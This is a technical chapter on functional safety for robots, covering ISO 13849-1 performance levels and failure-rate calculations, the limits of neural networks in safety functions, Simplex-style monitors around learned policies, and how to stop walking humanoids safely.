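The theorems about safety filters assume that the sensors measure correctly, the computer keeps running and the brakes engage. If the example arm's scanner freezes and keeps reporting the nearest person as 3 m away, the arm can hit someone at full speed even though the filter's mathematics is correct. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures. It covers the part of a machine's safety that depends on sensors, computers and switches working when needed.

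Machine builders often apply ISO 13849-1, which grades each safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close, by how rarely it fails. The grades are performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the most reliable. Builders may instead use IEC 62061, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

### How reliable a stop has to be

Designers first decide which performance level (PL) a safety function needs. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter for engineering students, describes the usual method, in which designers judge whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether those people could avoid the harm. If the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the function needs PL d when people can usually get out of the way and PL e when they can't.

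IFA (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, applies this to a machine that cuts stacks of paper. The stop needs PL e because the blade can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it falls too fast to dodge. The example arm could crush a hand against the bench. If the worker collects parts more than once every 15 minutes, the exposure counts as frequent. The stop then needs PL d if the worker can step aside, and PL e if the worker's hand is resting on the bench.

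Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously:

| Performance level | PFH | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

PFH counts only dangerous failures, so it excludes safe ones, such as a scanner stopping the arm for no reason. A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person comes too close before someone notices and repairs the fault. These rates still matter for large fleets. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night at a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d, should have about four dangerous failures a year.

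### Wear, self-tests and second channels

Engineers estimate PFH from how long the components last, how many of their failures the machine detects by itself, and how the components work together. For parts that wear out, manufacturers state B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure is then

MTTF_D = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year).

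Lundteigen uses a B10D of 2 million cycles for a contactor, an electrically operated switch that cuts the power to a motor. If the example arm's stop opens this contactor once a day, MTTF_D is about 55,000 years. If it opens the contactor once a minute for 16 hours a day, MTTF_D falls to 57 years. At this rate, a tenth of such contactors would fail dangerously in less than six years, so the contactor won't last 57 years.

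When every part in a chain has to work, the failure rates add. In Lundteigen's example, a circular saw must stop when someone opens its door. The door switch has an MTTF_D of 571 years and the contactor has one of 57 years, so together they have an MTTF_D of 52 years, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Without self-tests, that is PL c.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If the tests find 60% of the switch's failures and 75% of the contactor's, the weighted average is 73.6%, because the contactor fails ten times as often as the switch. The saw needs PL d, but according to the table in Lundteigen's chapter, a tested single chain with less than 90% coverage reaches only PL c. The saw therefore needs better tests or a second chain. Lundteigen concludes that the tested single chain provides PL d, but treats 73.6% as medium coverage, which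 starts at 90% in the same table.

ISO 13849-1 sorts such designs into five categories:

- Categories B and 1 have a single chain, or channel, without required tests. Category 1 uses components with a proven record. They can reach PL b and PL c respectively.
- Category 2 adds automatic tests and can reach PL d. The function can still fail between tests, so the machine normally has to test it at least 100 times as often as anyone needs it.
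- Category 3 keeps working after any single fault, usually because it has two channels, although several undetected faults can still disable it.
- Category 4 also detects faults before they can add up, or keeps working despite them. It can reach PL e.

One event can disable both channels, which limits the benefit of adding a second. IFA gives the example of a surge, which can knock out two ordinary industrial controllers that share a power supply. Suppose 10% of the saw's dangerous failures have such a common cause. Two channels without self-tests would then fail together at least 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, even if two separate faults never coincided. That rate falls in PL d and is more than twice the upper limit for PL e. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers of tested or redundant systems to score precautions such as separate cabling on a checklist for common-cause failures.

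Some designs fit none of the five categories. Lundteigen gives the example of a single door switch with two contactors, and recommends IEC 62061 for it. Designers can also split the function into parts that do fit, as IFA suggests, or use a Markov model of how the system moves between working and failed states. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) covers the Markov method.

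### An emergency stop, calculated

Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, has published a calculation for an emergency stop. It divides the function into detection, evaluation and reaction. Ding and colleagues reproduce the results under both standards:

| Part | Hardware | PFH, ISO 13849-1 | PFH, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
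| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

A total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. This rate is below the range for PL e, the highest level. The button and the contactors are both category 4, and automatic tests detect at least 99% of their dangerous failures. The safety controller and its modules account for about two thirds of the total.

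Nobody has measured these totals. The two standards' methods give PFH values that differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors, and IFA acknowledges that engineers can only approximate such probabilities. The totals are best read as evidence that hardware faults will be rare over a machine's working life, which ISO 13849-1 normally assumes to be 20 years.

The calculation also applies only to a stop triggered by a button press. If a scanner with a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷ triggered the example arm's stop instead, the total would be about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or PL d, and a better controller would hardly change that total.

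The calculation ends at the contactors that cut the power, on the assumption that the machine is harmless without power. IFA notes that this isn't true of a vertical axis, which can drop under its own weight, so the calculation also has to include the brake that holds the axis. A robot that needs power to keep its balance can't use a stop that cuts the power.

### Two classes of industrial robot

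The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required PL d with category 3, or an equivalent safety integrity level, for the safety functions of every industrial robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. As Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain, a robot belongs to Class I only if it meets all three of these limits:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg;
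- its tool can't exceed 250 mm/s;
- it can't press with more than 50 N.

All other robots belong to Class II. The class depends on what the hardware can do, so a software speed limit doesn't put a robot in Class I. The example arm can reach 1 m/s, so it is a Class II robot even if its operator never runs it above 250 mm/s.

Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b, because a failure should do little harm. Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 N is below the pain limits for every part of the body studied. In the Mainz experiments, however, a force of 15 N or less on the chewing muscle caused pain in half the volunteers, so a Class I robot can still hurt someone's face.

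The tool can also make a weak robot dangerous. If an integrator fits a Class I robot with a welding torch, the application may need PL c or higher, but a stop that relies on the robot's own PL b function can't exceed PL b. Ferraro and colleagues suggest adding an independent safety function outside the robot, or improving the robot's own components and self-tests.

Class II robots can still meet the old requirement of PL d with category 3. Alternatively, they can now meet PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, which does not require a second channel. The committee debated this for years, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member at the chip maker Analog Devices. A single tested channel meets the limit with an MTTF_D of 62 years and 90% diagnostic coverage.

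The article argues that mandatory redundancy made little sense for modern electronics, because design errors are a greater concern than random faults and self-tests can run very often. Analog Devices sells such electronics and has an interest in the change, but the point about design errors is sound, since two identical channels share any design errors.

For the complete installation, ISO 10218-2 now lists a default performance level for each safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL d for a protective stop, which is triggered by a safeguard such as a scanner, and PL c for an emergency stop. The emergency stop in Siemens's calculation has a probability of dangerous failure per hour about 400 times lower than the PL c limit. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment.

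### Why learned models fit badly

A contactor has a failure rate because it wears out and breaks at random, but a neural network doesn't wear out. If it fails to detect a person in a grey coat against a grey wall, it will fail again under the same conditions. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Only changing the design or how the system is used can remove it, and it has no MTTF_D.

Checking what the network has learned is harder than dealing with faults in the computer that runs it. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024) notes that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults such as a flipped bit in memory.

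For ordinary safety software, engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to a risk, and test each one separately. A neural network's requirements are only implicit in its training data. Examples that teach it to recognise crouching people may change how it responds to standing people, so engineers can't check one requirement at a time. Tests designed around a program's structure don't help much either, because a network's structure doesn't correspond to that of its task. If the workplace changes after training, the network may also perform worse without any part failing.

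Duplicating the hardware does not solve these problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, put a neural network that detects people directly in the path of a robot's stop command. Two low-cost computers run in parallel, and if one fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. The researchers aim for category 3 and PL d. The design handles a crashed computer well, but if both computers run the same network on similar images, they will probably miss the same person.

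The safety rule in this system shows another kind of systematic failure. A large language model helped derive it from the text of ISO 13849-1, subject to review by engineers. The robot must stay at least as far away as the person and the robot can close in during the signal delay, plus 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the example arm this comes to

2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.64 m,

less than half the 1.31 m that the separation formula requires. The person keeps walking while the arm brakes, which takes 0.5 s and adds 0.80 m, and the extra half of the braking distance covers only 0.13 m of that. Two computers that follow this rule perfectly would both brake too late.

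### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The report contains no binding requirements, and the examples here are illustrations, not official classifications:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | The neural network that stopped the soldering robot on a production line |
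| A2 | Works within the safety function but makes no decisions for it | A network that helps to diagnose a dirty scanner |
| B1, B2 | Helps only while engineers develop the function | The camera that proposed protective zones for an engineer to review |
| C | Is outside the function but affects it indirectly | A robot policy that often triggers the protective stop |
| D | Is outside the function and can't affect it | A policy that engineers have fully separated from the safety system |

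The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as checking that the test data cover every hazard in the risk assessment. No known set of methods can yet reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, so developers have a strong reason to keep a learned policy out of the safety function.

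ISO and IEC have been developing a set of requirements, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use it together with the existing standards, so it won't replace ISO 13849-1. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

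### A simple monitor for a complicated policy

The usual way to keep a learned policy out of the safety function is the Simplex architecture, also known as run-time assurance. A complicated, unverified controller normally runs the robot. A simple monitor checks whether the robot can still reach a safe state, and hands control to a simple backup controller if the robot is about to lose that ability. The safety filters that switch to a fallback work in the same way, but Simplex also requires the monitor, the backup and everything they depend on to be reliable enough to count as a safety function.

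For the example arm, the policy could be a vision-language-action model (VLA) with billions of parameters. The monitor needs only the distance measured by a laser scanner, the arm's speed and the separation formula, and the backup is full braking. Engineers can implement this in a few lines of code on a safety controller and test it thoroughly. The PFH calculation includes the scanner, the controller, the contactors and the brakes, but not the VLA, so developers can retrain the VLA without repeating most of the testing and calculation.

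ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes several versions of this arrangement. The backup may be another controller or may switch off the power. A supervisor may instead limit the AI's commands to a safe range, and the report names barrier functions as a way to calculate that range for systems with inertia. The report warns that limits that are too simple can restrict the AI so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

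The arrangement fails if the policy and the monitor aren't separate. If they share a computer, a policy that uses up the memory can stop the monitor. If both get the distance from the same camera, a camera fault can give both the wrong distance. IFA states that ordinary software must never overwrite safety-related values and that safety signals must always take priority.

Even a policy that is well separated from the safety function can wear it out by triggering it too often. If the VLA steers toward people so often that the monitor opens the contactor once a minute instead of once a day, the contactor's MTTF_D drops from 55,000 years to 57 years. In a category 2 system, the machine would normally also have to test the function every 0.6 s, unless it tests at the moment of each demand and can still stop in time. ISO/IEC TR 5469's examples of usage level C include a change in how often the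 safety system has to act, so such a policy may not qualify for level D. Training a policy to avoid triggering the monitor therefore helps safety as well as productivity.

The backup also has to work from wherever the policy has taken the robot. Full braking is a good backup for the example arm, but locked brakes don't free a trapped hand, and a walking robot may fall if it brakes fully.

### When the monitor has to recognise things

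A scanner can measure the distance to the nearest surface without machine learning, but it can't distinguish the bowl a robot should pick up from the milk carton it should avoid, or detect that a cup is about to spill. A monitor that must do this usually needs a neural network, which puts the part that nobody could verify back inside the safety function. Hu and colleagues, for example, attributed most of the collisions that occurred with their AEGIS filter in use to perception errors, which a more reliable computer wouldn't have prevented.

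Engineers can try to make the network signal when its output is uncertain, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor can also check whether an image resembles the training data, but simple limits on the input rarely reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs have as many dimensions as an image.

Engineers can also use several different networks to check one another. The report suggests having separate teams build them with different training data, labelling rules and sensors. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1% of the people who approach, and the robot stops if either one detects someone. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01% of people. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as poor lighting, both miss about 0.1% of people. With 100 people approaching per day, that is about one person every ten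 days. The detectors would pick up some of these people in a later image, in time for the robot to stop, but successive images are so similar that engineers can't count on it.

For collisions with people, the simplest solution is to do without recognition. A scanner that treats every unexpected object as a person causes unnecessary stops, but its PFH is a meaningful measure of its reliability. The two companies that hosted the zone-planning experiment in the second section insisted on such a scanner. A robot that has to work in close contact with people and objects can't treat everything as a person, so it needs other protection, such as low speed and limited force. No comparable solution exists for hazards like the spilled cup, where a learned monitor can lower the risk but can't yet support a claim of PL d.

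### What testing can prove

If engineers can't calculate a learned system's failure rate, they could try to measure it. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This "rule of three" explains why 100 simulated trials without a collision still allowed a failure rate of up to 3%. The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a function fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the upper limit of PL d, a developer needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 robot-years. PL e takes ten times as long. Confirming the figure for Siemens's emergency stop would take about 46,600 robot-years.

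A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but one dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also have to come from the same software version, running in conditions similar to those of customers. If developers retrain the network every month, they would need more than 4,000 robots to finish the test before the next version.

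Hardware engineers avoid this problem by testing components and calculating the rest. At one operation per second, a test bench puts a contactor through 2 million operations in 23 days. Nobody can speed up a neural network's failures this way, because they depend on the situations it encounters, and a faster computer doesn't make rare situations more common.

Testing can still support narrower claims. If a person detector finds the person in each of 3,000 independently chosen scenes, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 0.1% of people in such scenes. If 100 people approach the robot per day, a 0.1% miss rate would mean about four missed people per thousand hours, thousands of times the rate of dangerous failures that PL d permits. The scenes can't be successive images from one video, because those would mostly repeat the same test.

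ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, so that their share of the tests reflects their risk. Simulation makes this practical and can include accidents too dangerous to stage. Developers then have to use physical tests to show that the simulator behaves like the real robot, including its hardware delays. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also recommends repeating the final test of a stopping function several times on site, since a single successful stop gives little information about how much the stopping time varies.

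### Harm without a fault

In the first section, a controller drove the example arm into a person. In the second, school pupils crawled under a sensor's detection zone. No component had failed in either case, so even a perfect PFH would not have prevented the harm.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because a system's abilities are too limited for its situation, or because people use it in a way its designers should have foreseen. The remedy is to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or restrict where and how people use it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 refers to ISO 21448 as one of the few safety standards that deal with AI.

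For the example arm, a frozen scanner is a fault, and a self-test can detect it. A scanner that works as specified but can't see someone crawling below its beam has a limitation, and it will pass every self-test. The designer could lower the beam or add another sensor. If a learned detector misses people who carry large boxes, the remedy may be more training data or a rule against carrying boxes through that area while the robot runs.

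Designers won't think of every triggering condition in advance. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore recommends running real-world tests to find hazards missing from the risk assessment, and recording incidents during use so that developers can add them to later tests. Monitoring has to continue because the workplace can change after testing ends. A detector trained on workers in orange vests may start missing people when the company switches to dark blue vests, even though every hardware self-test will still pass.

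## Stopping a robot that must keep its balance

A protective stop on an industrial arm usually ends with contactors cutting power to its motors. A walking humanoid would fall if its motors lost power, so it needs working motors, sensors and software to stop safely. A fault in any of them can make it fall during a stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, but leaves them powered afterward.

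Suppose the example arm has spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open. When the power goes off, the springs close the brakes and the arm stops. A blackout or a broken cable has the same effect as a stop command. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, because losing power makes it safe.

A walking humanoid isn't fail-passive. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which reports the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 1.63 m and its mass as 66 kg. If such a robot toppled like a plank, the fall would release about 530 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of the example arm at top speed, and its head would hit the floor at almost 7 m/s. Locking the joints isn't a reliable way to prevent a fall, and Prather and Keller advise assuming that a locked pose is unstable.

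A category 1 stop can work for a humanoid if the robot first reaches a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting. A category 2 stop lets the robot remain standing, but ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

According to *Built for the Real World* by Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, the third-generation robot initially had only a remote emergency stop. The company then connected it to an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. In a March 2025 press release on Business Wire, the company said such controllers provide safety functions at PL d. Such a controller can order a stop reliably, but Digit still has to keep its balance while it slows down.

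### Where the foot has to land

A person who stumbles forward stops by putting a foot out in front. The capture point is the spot on the ground where the foot must land for the body to come to rest above it. Pratt, Carff and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for humanoid robots recovering from a push.

The derivation treats the robot as a single mass m on a weightless leg. The mass stays at a constant height z above flat ground. Let x be its horizontal position, v its speed and p the position of the foot. The leg pushes along the line from the foot to the mass. The vertical part of this force must equal the robot's weight, mg, so the horizontal part is mg(x − p)/z, and the mass accelerates at

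dv/dt = (g/z)(x − p).

If the mass is ahead of the foot, it speeds up, and if it is behind the foot, it slows down. To stop, the robot therefore has to place its foot ahead of the mass. To find out how far ahead, write ω = √(g/z) and define

ξ = x + v/ω = x + v/√(g/z).

Because x changes at the rate v, ξ changes at the rate

dξ/dt = v + ω(x − p) = ω(ξ − p).

If the foot lands at ξ, this rate is zero and ξ stays where it is. The definition of ξ also gives v = ω(ξ − x), so the mass slows as it approaches ξ and comes to rest above it, which makes ξ the capture point. If the foot is anywhere else, the gap between the foot and the capture point grows exponentially until the robot shifts its weight or takes another step.

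For a humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.65 m high, ω is 3.9 per second. At a walking speed of 0.6 m/s, the capture point is 0.15 m ahead of the centre of mass. The robot can shift its weight toward its toes, so it can stop without a step if the capture point is still above its foot. A small humanoid's foot is usually too short to reach that far. If the toes reach 0.12 m ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can stop on the spot only from speeds up to 0.47 m/s, so at 0.6 m/s it must take a step first.

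The step must also be quick. With the robot's weight on its toes, the capture point starts 3.4 cm beyond them, and this gap more than doubles every 0.2 s. If the other foot takes 0.3 s to land, the capture point is by then 0.23 m ahead of where the centre of mass started. A robot that froze mid-step would tip forward over its toes.

The model leaves out slipping feet, changes in height and arm movements that help the robot balance. The capture point also describes only the present moment, so it doesn't show that a robot is about to lose its balance by picking up a heavy box. Prather and Keller suggest the capture point as a starting point for standard measures of stability, but want those measures to include predictions of the robot's planned motion.

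### A conventional safety chain around a humanoid

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how far existing standards can cover stopping a humanoid robot. They surrounded a Unitree G1 with ordinary certified safety equipment. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

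If someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency-stop button, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link. The robot must then come to a balanced standstill and wait until an operator resets the system. In case the link fails, a watchdog timer stops the robot if no valid message arrives within 192 ms.

Two contactors carried out the stop in the Siemens calculation from the previous section. The G1 doesn't use contactors to stop. Instead, a program on its onboard computer receives the stop command and passes it to the walking controller, which has to stop the robot without letting it fall. The computer isn't safety-rated hardware, and nobody has established a failure rate for the walking controller. Without these figures, the complete stop has no PFH or performance level, however reliable the light curtain is.

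Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. Established methods can assess the conventional equipment, up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller. The gap lies in the robot's own part of the stop. The researchers don't claim a performance level for the whole system.

A more abrupt stop isn't necessarily safer, because it can make the robot fall by disturbing it more than its balance controller can correct. The robot can slow down quickly if the command arrives when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to complete the step first. Designers therefore need to base distance calculations on the slowest stop, which begins mid-step.

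Even after a successful stop, the robot needs power and working software for as long as it stands. Because the power stays on, the stop is closer to category 2 than to category 1, which Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to.

### From stopping time to distance

The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 s to stop after it received the command. Before that, the light curtain takes 11 ms to respond, the input module up to 10 ms, the safety controller up to 40 ms and reception on the robot up to 20 ms. The researchers measured a delay of up to 39 ms on the wireless link. The longest times add up to 1.12 s, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1 s and give as the worst case.

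However, the watchdog accepts messages that take up to 192 ms, so a stop command could take much longer to arrive than any the researchers measured and still not trigger the watchdog. If the delay is 192 ms instead of the measured value, the worst case is 1.27 s.

The ISO 13855 rule multiplies the response time by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. In the table, the last column also allows for the robot walking toward the person at 0.6 m/s, on the cautious assumption that it keeps up this speed until it has stopped:

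| Case | Time | Distance the person walks | Distance person and robot cover together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's fastest stop alone | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.66 m |
| Robot's slowest stop alone | 1.0 s | 1.60 m | 2.20 m |
| Whole response, measured network delay | 1.12 s | 1.79 m | 2.46 m |
| Whole response, watchdog limit | 1.27 s | 2.04 m | 2.80 m |
| Slowest stop after lost communication | 1.3 s | 2.08 m | 2.86 m |

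A light curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick would add another 0.13 m to each distance. A person walks only 0.96 m before the example arm has stopped. Distances of more than 2 m are hard to provide around a cell this small, so it matters that the choice of network delay changes the last column by 34 cm. Ding and colleagues limit the robot's own contribution by restricting where and how fast it walks.

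To test communication failures, the researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s. They report that this matches the watchdog limit plus the stopping time, but those add up to at most 1.19 s, so at least one stop took about 0.1 s longer than the calculated maximum. Although the robot never fell in the twelve trials, its true fall rate in such stops could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers leave measurements of stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

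### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could avoid situations in which it can't stop safely if it recognised them in advance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a method called PRISM to train a neural network to recognise such situations in advance.

They start from a fixed fallback controller, which tries to bring the robot to a minimum risk condition, the stable state a system should reach when it can't safely carry on. For the G1, this means standing upright on both feet with its arms in a set position. For each state x, they define

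V(x) is the probability that the fallback, started from x, brings the robot to this pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation.

The safe-stoppable set contains every state in which V(x) is at least α, the confidence the designer requires. A better fallback can make the set larger. The fallback resembles the backup manoeuvres that safety filters use, except that it only has to succeed with a given probability.

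Computing V exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 joints, so the researchers estimated it from simulations. They recorded the robot picking up an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then loaded recorded states into a simulator, ran the fallback from each one, and labelled the state safe or unsafe based on the result. Running the same tests on a real robot would require bringing it into each state first, and a failed stop could damage it.

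Most of the recorded states are clearly safe and teach the network little. PRISM therefore concentrates on states near the boundary of the safe-stoppable set. It trains a first network on three recorded runs and finds where its errors are largest. It then adds three more runs, takes more samples from the parts that resemble those errors, and trains the network again. The table compares this with sampling at regular intervals:

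| Source of the runs | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation | Regular | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation | Regular | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real robot | Regular | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
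| Real robot | Regular | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

The most important measure is the false-safe rate, the share of unsafe states that the network classifies as safe. In simulation, PRISM's false-safe rate was close to that of regular sampling with 54 runs, though PRISM used 42% fewer labelled states. Its rate was much lower than that of regular sampling with 30 runs, which used about as many labelled states as PRISM. Some of that advantage may come from the greater variety in PRISM's 54 runs.

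For the hardware test, the researchers used five new runs of the real G1. But they labeled the runs by replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so the test shows whether the network's output matches the simulator's, not whether the real robot would have stopped safely. The conveyor and other obstacles were virtual, which avoided real collisions. The network didn't trigger any stops, and Sun and colleagues leave that to future work.

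In simulation, the typical unsafe state led to a collision rather than a loss of balance. The robot's legs stood still, but its upper body hit something as it moved to the final pose. The fallback has no information about where the conveyor is, so the estimated risk was high while the robot picked up or put down the object and low while it walked. Balance mattered more when the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor. The robot's feet then gripped so well that it tipped over them as it braked, and the false-safe rate rose from 11.2% to 25.3%.

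### Why 99% accuracy is not a failure rate

A designer can make the monitor stricter by changing its threshold. At the strictest setting, it classified only 0.6% of unsafe states as safe, but it also classified 38% of safe states as unsafe. A robot that stopped at every warning would therefore get little work done.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. Their threshold resembles the SIL 2 target for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year, which may fail up to once in every 100 times they are needed. A working robot needs its safety functions far more often, so machine builders have to show a low failure rate per hour. If the G1 entered an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of these states, the monitor would fail dangerously 6 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 6,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2.

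The 0.6% depends on which states the robot encounters. In the friction test, the false-safe rate more than doubled on a floor with more grip. The monitor's mistakes are also systematic failures, like those of the person detectors in the previous section. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't provide the evidence needed to certify a failure rate.

Designers can still use the monitor to improve the fallback. Since many failures involve the upper body, a fallback that pulled the arms in before moving to the final pose might succeed from more states. Sun and colleagues also propose a separate recovery controller that would bring the robot back into the safe-stoppable set before it stops.

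### Predicting falls and falling more softly

Some falls will happen however good the controller is, for example when a push is too strong. The capture point is one way to predict them. If it lies farther away than the robot can step in time, the robot can't recover with a single step. The prediction has to come early because the capture point can move quickly. If the robot in the walking example froze with its weight on its toes, the capture point would move from 3.4 cm to 24 cm beyond them within half a second. A more sensitive detector gives more warning but may also make the robot drop to the floor when it could have recovered.

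Once a fall is unavoidable, the robot can try to land more gently. Ding and colleagues cite two examples. In 2002 Fujiwara and colleagues presented a way to control a humanoid's fall to limit damage, named after *ukemi*, the judo technique of falling safely. In 2015 Ha and Liu planned falls with several contacts, which can spread the impact over more than one part of the body.

Crouching before a fall also helps. If the average humanoid folded to half its height before it toppled, the energy of the fall would drop from about 530 to 260 joules, and its head would land at 4.9 m/s instead of 6.9 m/s. That is still far above the 0.28 m/s at which even a very heavy robot is allowed to strike someone's chest. Falling softly can save the robot from damage, but people still need to keep their distance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most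 of which concentrate on physical safety, including how to handle falls, while fewer deal with standards.

Prather and Keller describe how a humanoid might behave when someone approaches. It would stand almost motionless with both feet on the ground, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The keep-clear zone could have a radius equal to the robot's height and extend further in the direction it is moving. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed rule. They also mention soft contact points, a low centre of mass, airbags and overhead gantries as physical safeguards.

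Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, stops or sits down if necessary when people are near. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to work behind barriers, and that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. The company's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would only show, at 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls within PL a.

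### Missing tests and a standard in draft

According to Prather and Keller, most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable without power. The American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots doesn't exclude legged ones, but it covers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. Many standards also require that a stop introduce no new hazards. But a humanoid may have to step or swing its arms to stop, and either movement could hit someone.

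Prather and Keller also consider performance levels insufficient for balance, because a robot can fall without a component failing, depending on the floor, the load and any push it receives. They recommend also analysing such limitations, as ISO 21448 does for cars. They point out that nobody knows how to apply the force limits developed for robot arms to contact between people and humanoids.

No standard tests for humanoids had been published when the study group reported in September 2025. The group suggests pushing a standing robot and measuring how much force it withstands, counting falls on uneven ground, and making a robot fall on purpose to measure the impact. Users could then require better results in a public building than in a factory with trained staff. But testers can't cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and researchers haven't yet shown that good test results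 predict safe behaviour at work. The group therefore also wants standards for controllers, such as limits that keep the robot in a state from which it can still take a stable step.

ISO is developing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics* gives the original proposal's reasons for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. A second part of the new standard will cover complete installations.

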